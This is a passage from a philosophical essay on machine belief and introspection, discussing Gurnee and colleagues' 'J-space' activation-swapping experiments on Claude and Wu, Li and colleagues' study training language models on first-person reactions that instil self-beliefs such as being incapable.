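Gurnee and colleagues tried to separate what a model can put into words from everything else it represents. They looked for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later, across many different texts. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list of numbers that the model has at layer $\ell$ for position $t$ in a text. They calculated

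$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

The fraction measures how a small change in those numbers would affect the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The $\mathbb{E}$ means they averaged this effect over positions in a thousand texts. Because the model turns its final layer into words, they could use $J_\ell$ to find a pattern for each word in its vocabulary. The averaging is meant to pick out patterns that make a word available to say, rather than patterns that happened to produce it in one text. J-space is their name for the activity that a small number of these patterns can add up to. It accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

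In one test, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. It had "soccer" in its J-space and answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". This is a test of report, and the result is not very surprising, since they had chosen the patterns for their effect on what the model says. The result was less predictable when they asked it to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared nowhere in the text but was in the J-space, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The model was using the thought of a spider to work out the number of legs.

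To test whether the J-space had a special role, Gurnee and colleagues found the pattern for a concept by another method and divided it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. They swapped just one of these parts for the matching part of another concept's pattern. The table gives the share of trials in which the swap had the intended effect. A naming trial counted if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and a reasoning trial counted if the new conclusion was the most likely answer.

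| Part exchanged | Naming an item it was thinking of | Reasoning through an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space produced most of the effect, though it made up only 6–7% of the variation in the patterns they used for naming and roughly 10–15% in those for reasoning. Stich suspected it is no accident that people can both become aware of their beliefs and reason from them. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude, where the representations it can report are largely the ones it reasons with. This makes it seem less likely that a model would have a state like the chess player's in version B, which is widely usable but never put into words. Such a state is still possible, because the method finds only concepts that have a single word,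 or part of a word, in the model's vocabulary. It could miss a widely used preference that nobody has a word for.

The model also used some information in ways that did not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the replacement nearly always changed the answers to questions but hardly affected the continuations.

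This looks very much like the difference between a belief and a subdoxastic state. Some representation of the language keeps the model writing Spanish, whatever it now reports about the passage, much as a stored grammar guides a speaker. The representation in the J-space can serve as a premise in inferences about authors, greetings and currencies, so it comes much closer to meeting the minimal condition.

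In another experiment, the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right place, but no number appeared in its J-space. When asked how long a line was, the model answered correctly, and numbers appeared in its J-space. Numbers also appeared when the researchers asked for only the first letter of the number. When they then replaced a number in the forties with one in the sixties, the model's answer changed from F to S, but the same replacement did not change where it broke its lines.

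As with Hess's photographs, it is hard to say whether the model had access to the line length before anyone asked. The question might bring existing information into the J-space, or it might make the model count again. Gurnee and colleagues say that the same information is available in both tasks, but they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

They also tested whether many processes could use one representation. When they swapped the model's representation of France for that of China in sentences about a country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the answers for China. Over sixteen kinds of sentence about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they made it twice as strong. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The swap changes which country the model is processing but not what the model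 takes to be true of China, such as that its capital is Beijing. The results are therefore better evidence that the model has reusable concepts, which Davies thought beliefs were made of, than that a particular belief is accessible.

The method also doesn't show how concepts fit together. If "knight", "bishop" and "more" were all in a model's J-space, we could not tell from this which piece it valued more highly. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also suggest that we could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. That definition would be reasonable, but we could not then cite the J-space to explain why automatic tasks don't need it.

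None of this shows whether a model has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to access consciousness but take no position on phenomenal consciousness. When they suppressed the strongest patterns in part of the J-space, Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical. So did its description of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience in general, whether it attributes that experience to itself or to someone else. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They are outside Anthropic, where Gurnee and Lindsey did their research, but they questioned the team during the study, which changed partly in response.

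Gurnee and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour by changing what it was ready to say. They trained it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the original situations when nobody interrupted it, and suppressing the ethical words in its J-space undid much of the improvement.

### Training on discouraged reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes what a person feels, notices and attempts. They wrote inventories and training texts around six such beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites. They trained ten models, each in six versions, on a few hundred immediate reactions to everyday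 events such as a late bus. Each version's reactions all came from one belief but hardly ever stated it.

The researchers then gave each version questions about 96 situations, with six replies to choose from. They concentrated on five kinds of question that the training had not covered: general descriptions of oneself, rules for living, ways of coping, what one notices or remembers, and why things happen. Before training, the models chose the reply that matched a given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the reply that matched their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, and the increase appeared in all five kinds of question.

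When a model chose a reply of the same kind as its trained belief, negative or positive, it chose that belief itself about half the time, compared with a third by chance. A general gloominess would have raised the three negative beliefs equally. The exception was the belief of being unlovable, which made models choose "worthless" even more often than "unlovable". Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the effect, and shared wording did not account for it.

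This mainly tests use, and the best evidence comes from tasks that were not about the self. Wu and colleagues gave the models factual questions with "I don't know" as one of the options. Without that option, the "incapable" and "capable" versions answered about the same number correctly. On questions that both got right, the "incapable" version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know" when that option was offered. It was also more likely to give up after hearing that an answer was wrong. Models trained on the belief that they are worthless were less likely to state a need of their own. The researchers had predicted which belief would matter most for each task, and the predictions about "I don't know" and about needs held in all five sets of models they tested.

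On the minimal condition, this is fairly good evidence that the training produced something more general than a habit of making negative remarks about buses. But Evans would want to know whether it serves different aims. Someone who believes she is incapable may decline to answer a question, bet against herself, or recommend a colleague for a job she wants done well. Wu and colleagues found effects on several tasks, but some depended only on whether the belief was negative, and one went against their prediction. They didn't test how the models respond to evidence against the belief.

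Two of their results make it less certain that "belief" is the right word. They measured how much more likely each reply had become when the model was merely asked to say something, and subtracted this from the reply's score. In the model they examined, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular, so much of the change may be a readiness to produce certain sentences in any situation. The models' judgements about other people also shifted about as much as their judgements about themselves. Someone who thinks everyone is incapable has a different belief from someone who thinks only she is, though both may be equally slow to answer.

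The study provides less evidence about what models can report. The models did not have to write anything; a model "chose" the reply to which it gave the highest average probability per word or part of a word. When the researchers gave two of the models standard questionnaires about self-esteem, loneliness and confidence in their abilities, the ratings became generally more negative or more positive but did not clearly separate the three kinds of belief. A scoring method added later separated them somewhat better. So a model's behaviour may show what it was trained on more specifically than its self-ratings do.

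It also doesn't test introspection, because the "incapable" models never had to explain why they chose "I don't know". If we asked one, it might well answer that it isn't very good at this sort of thing. That could correctly explain why it didn't answer, but it also closely resembles the sentences it learned to produce about a late bus.
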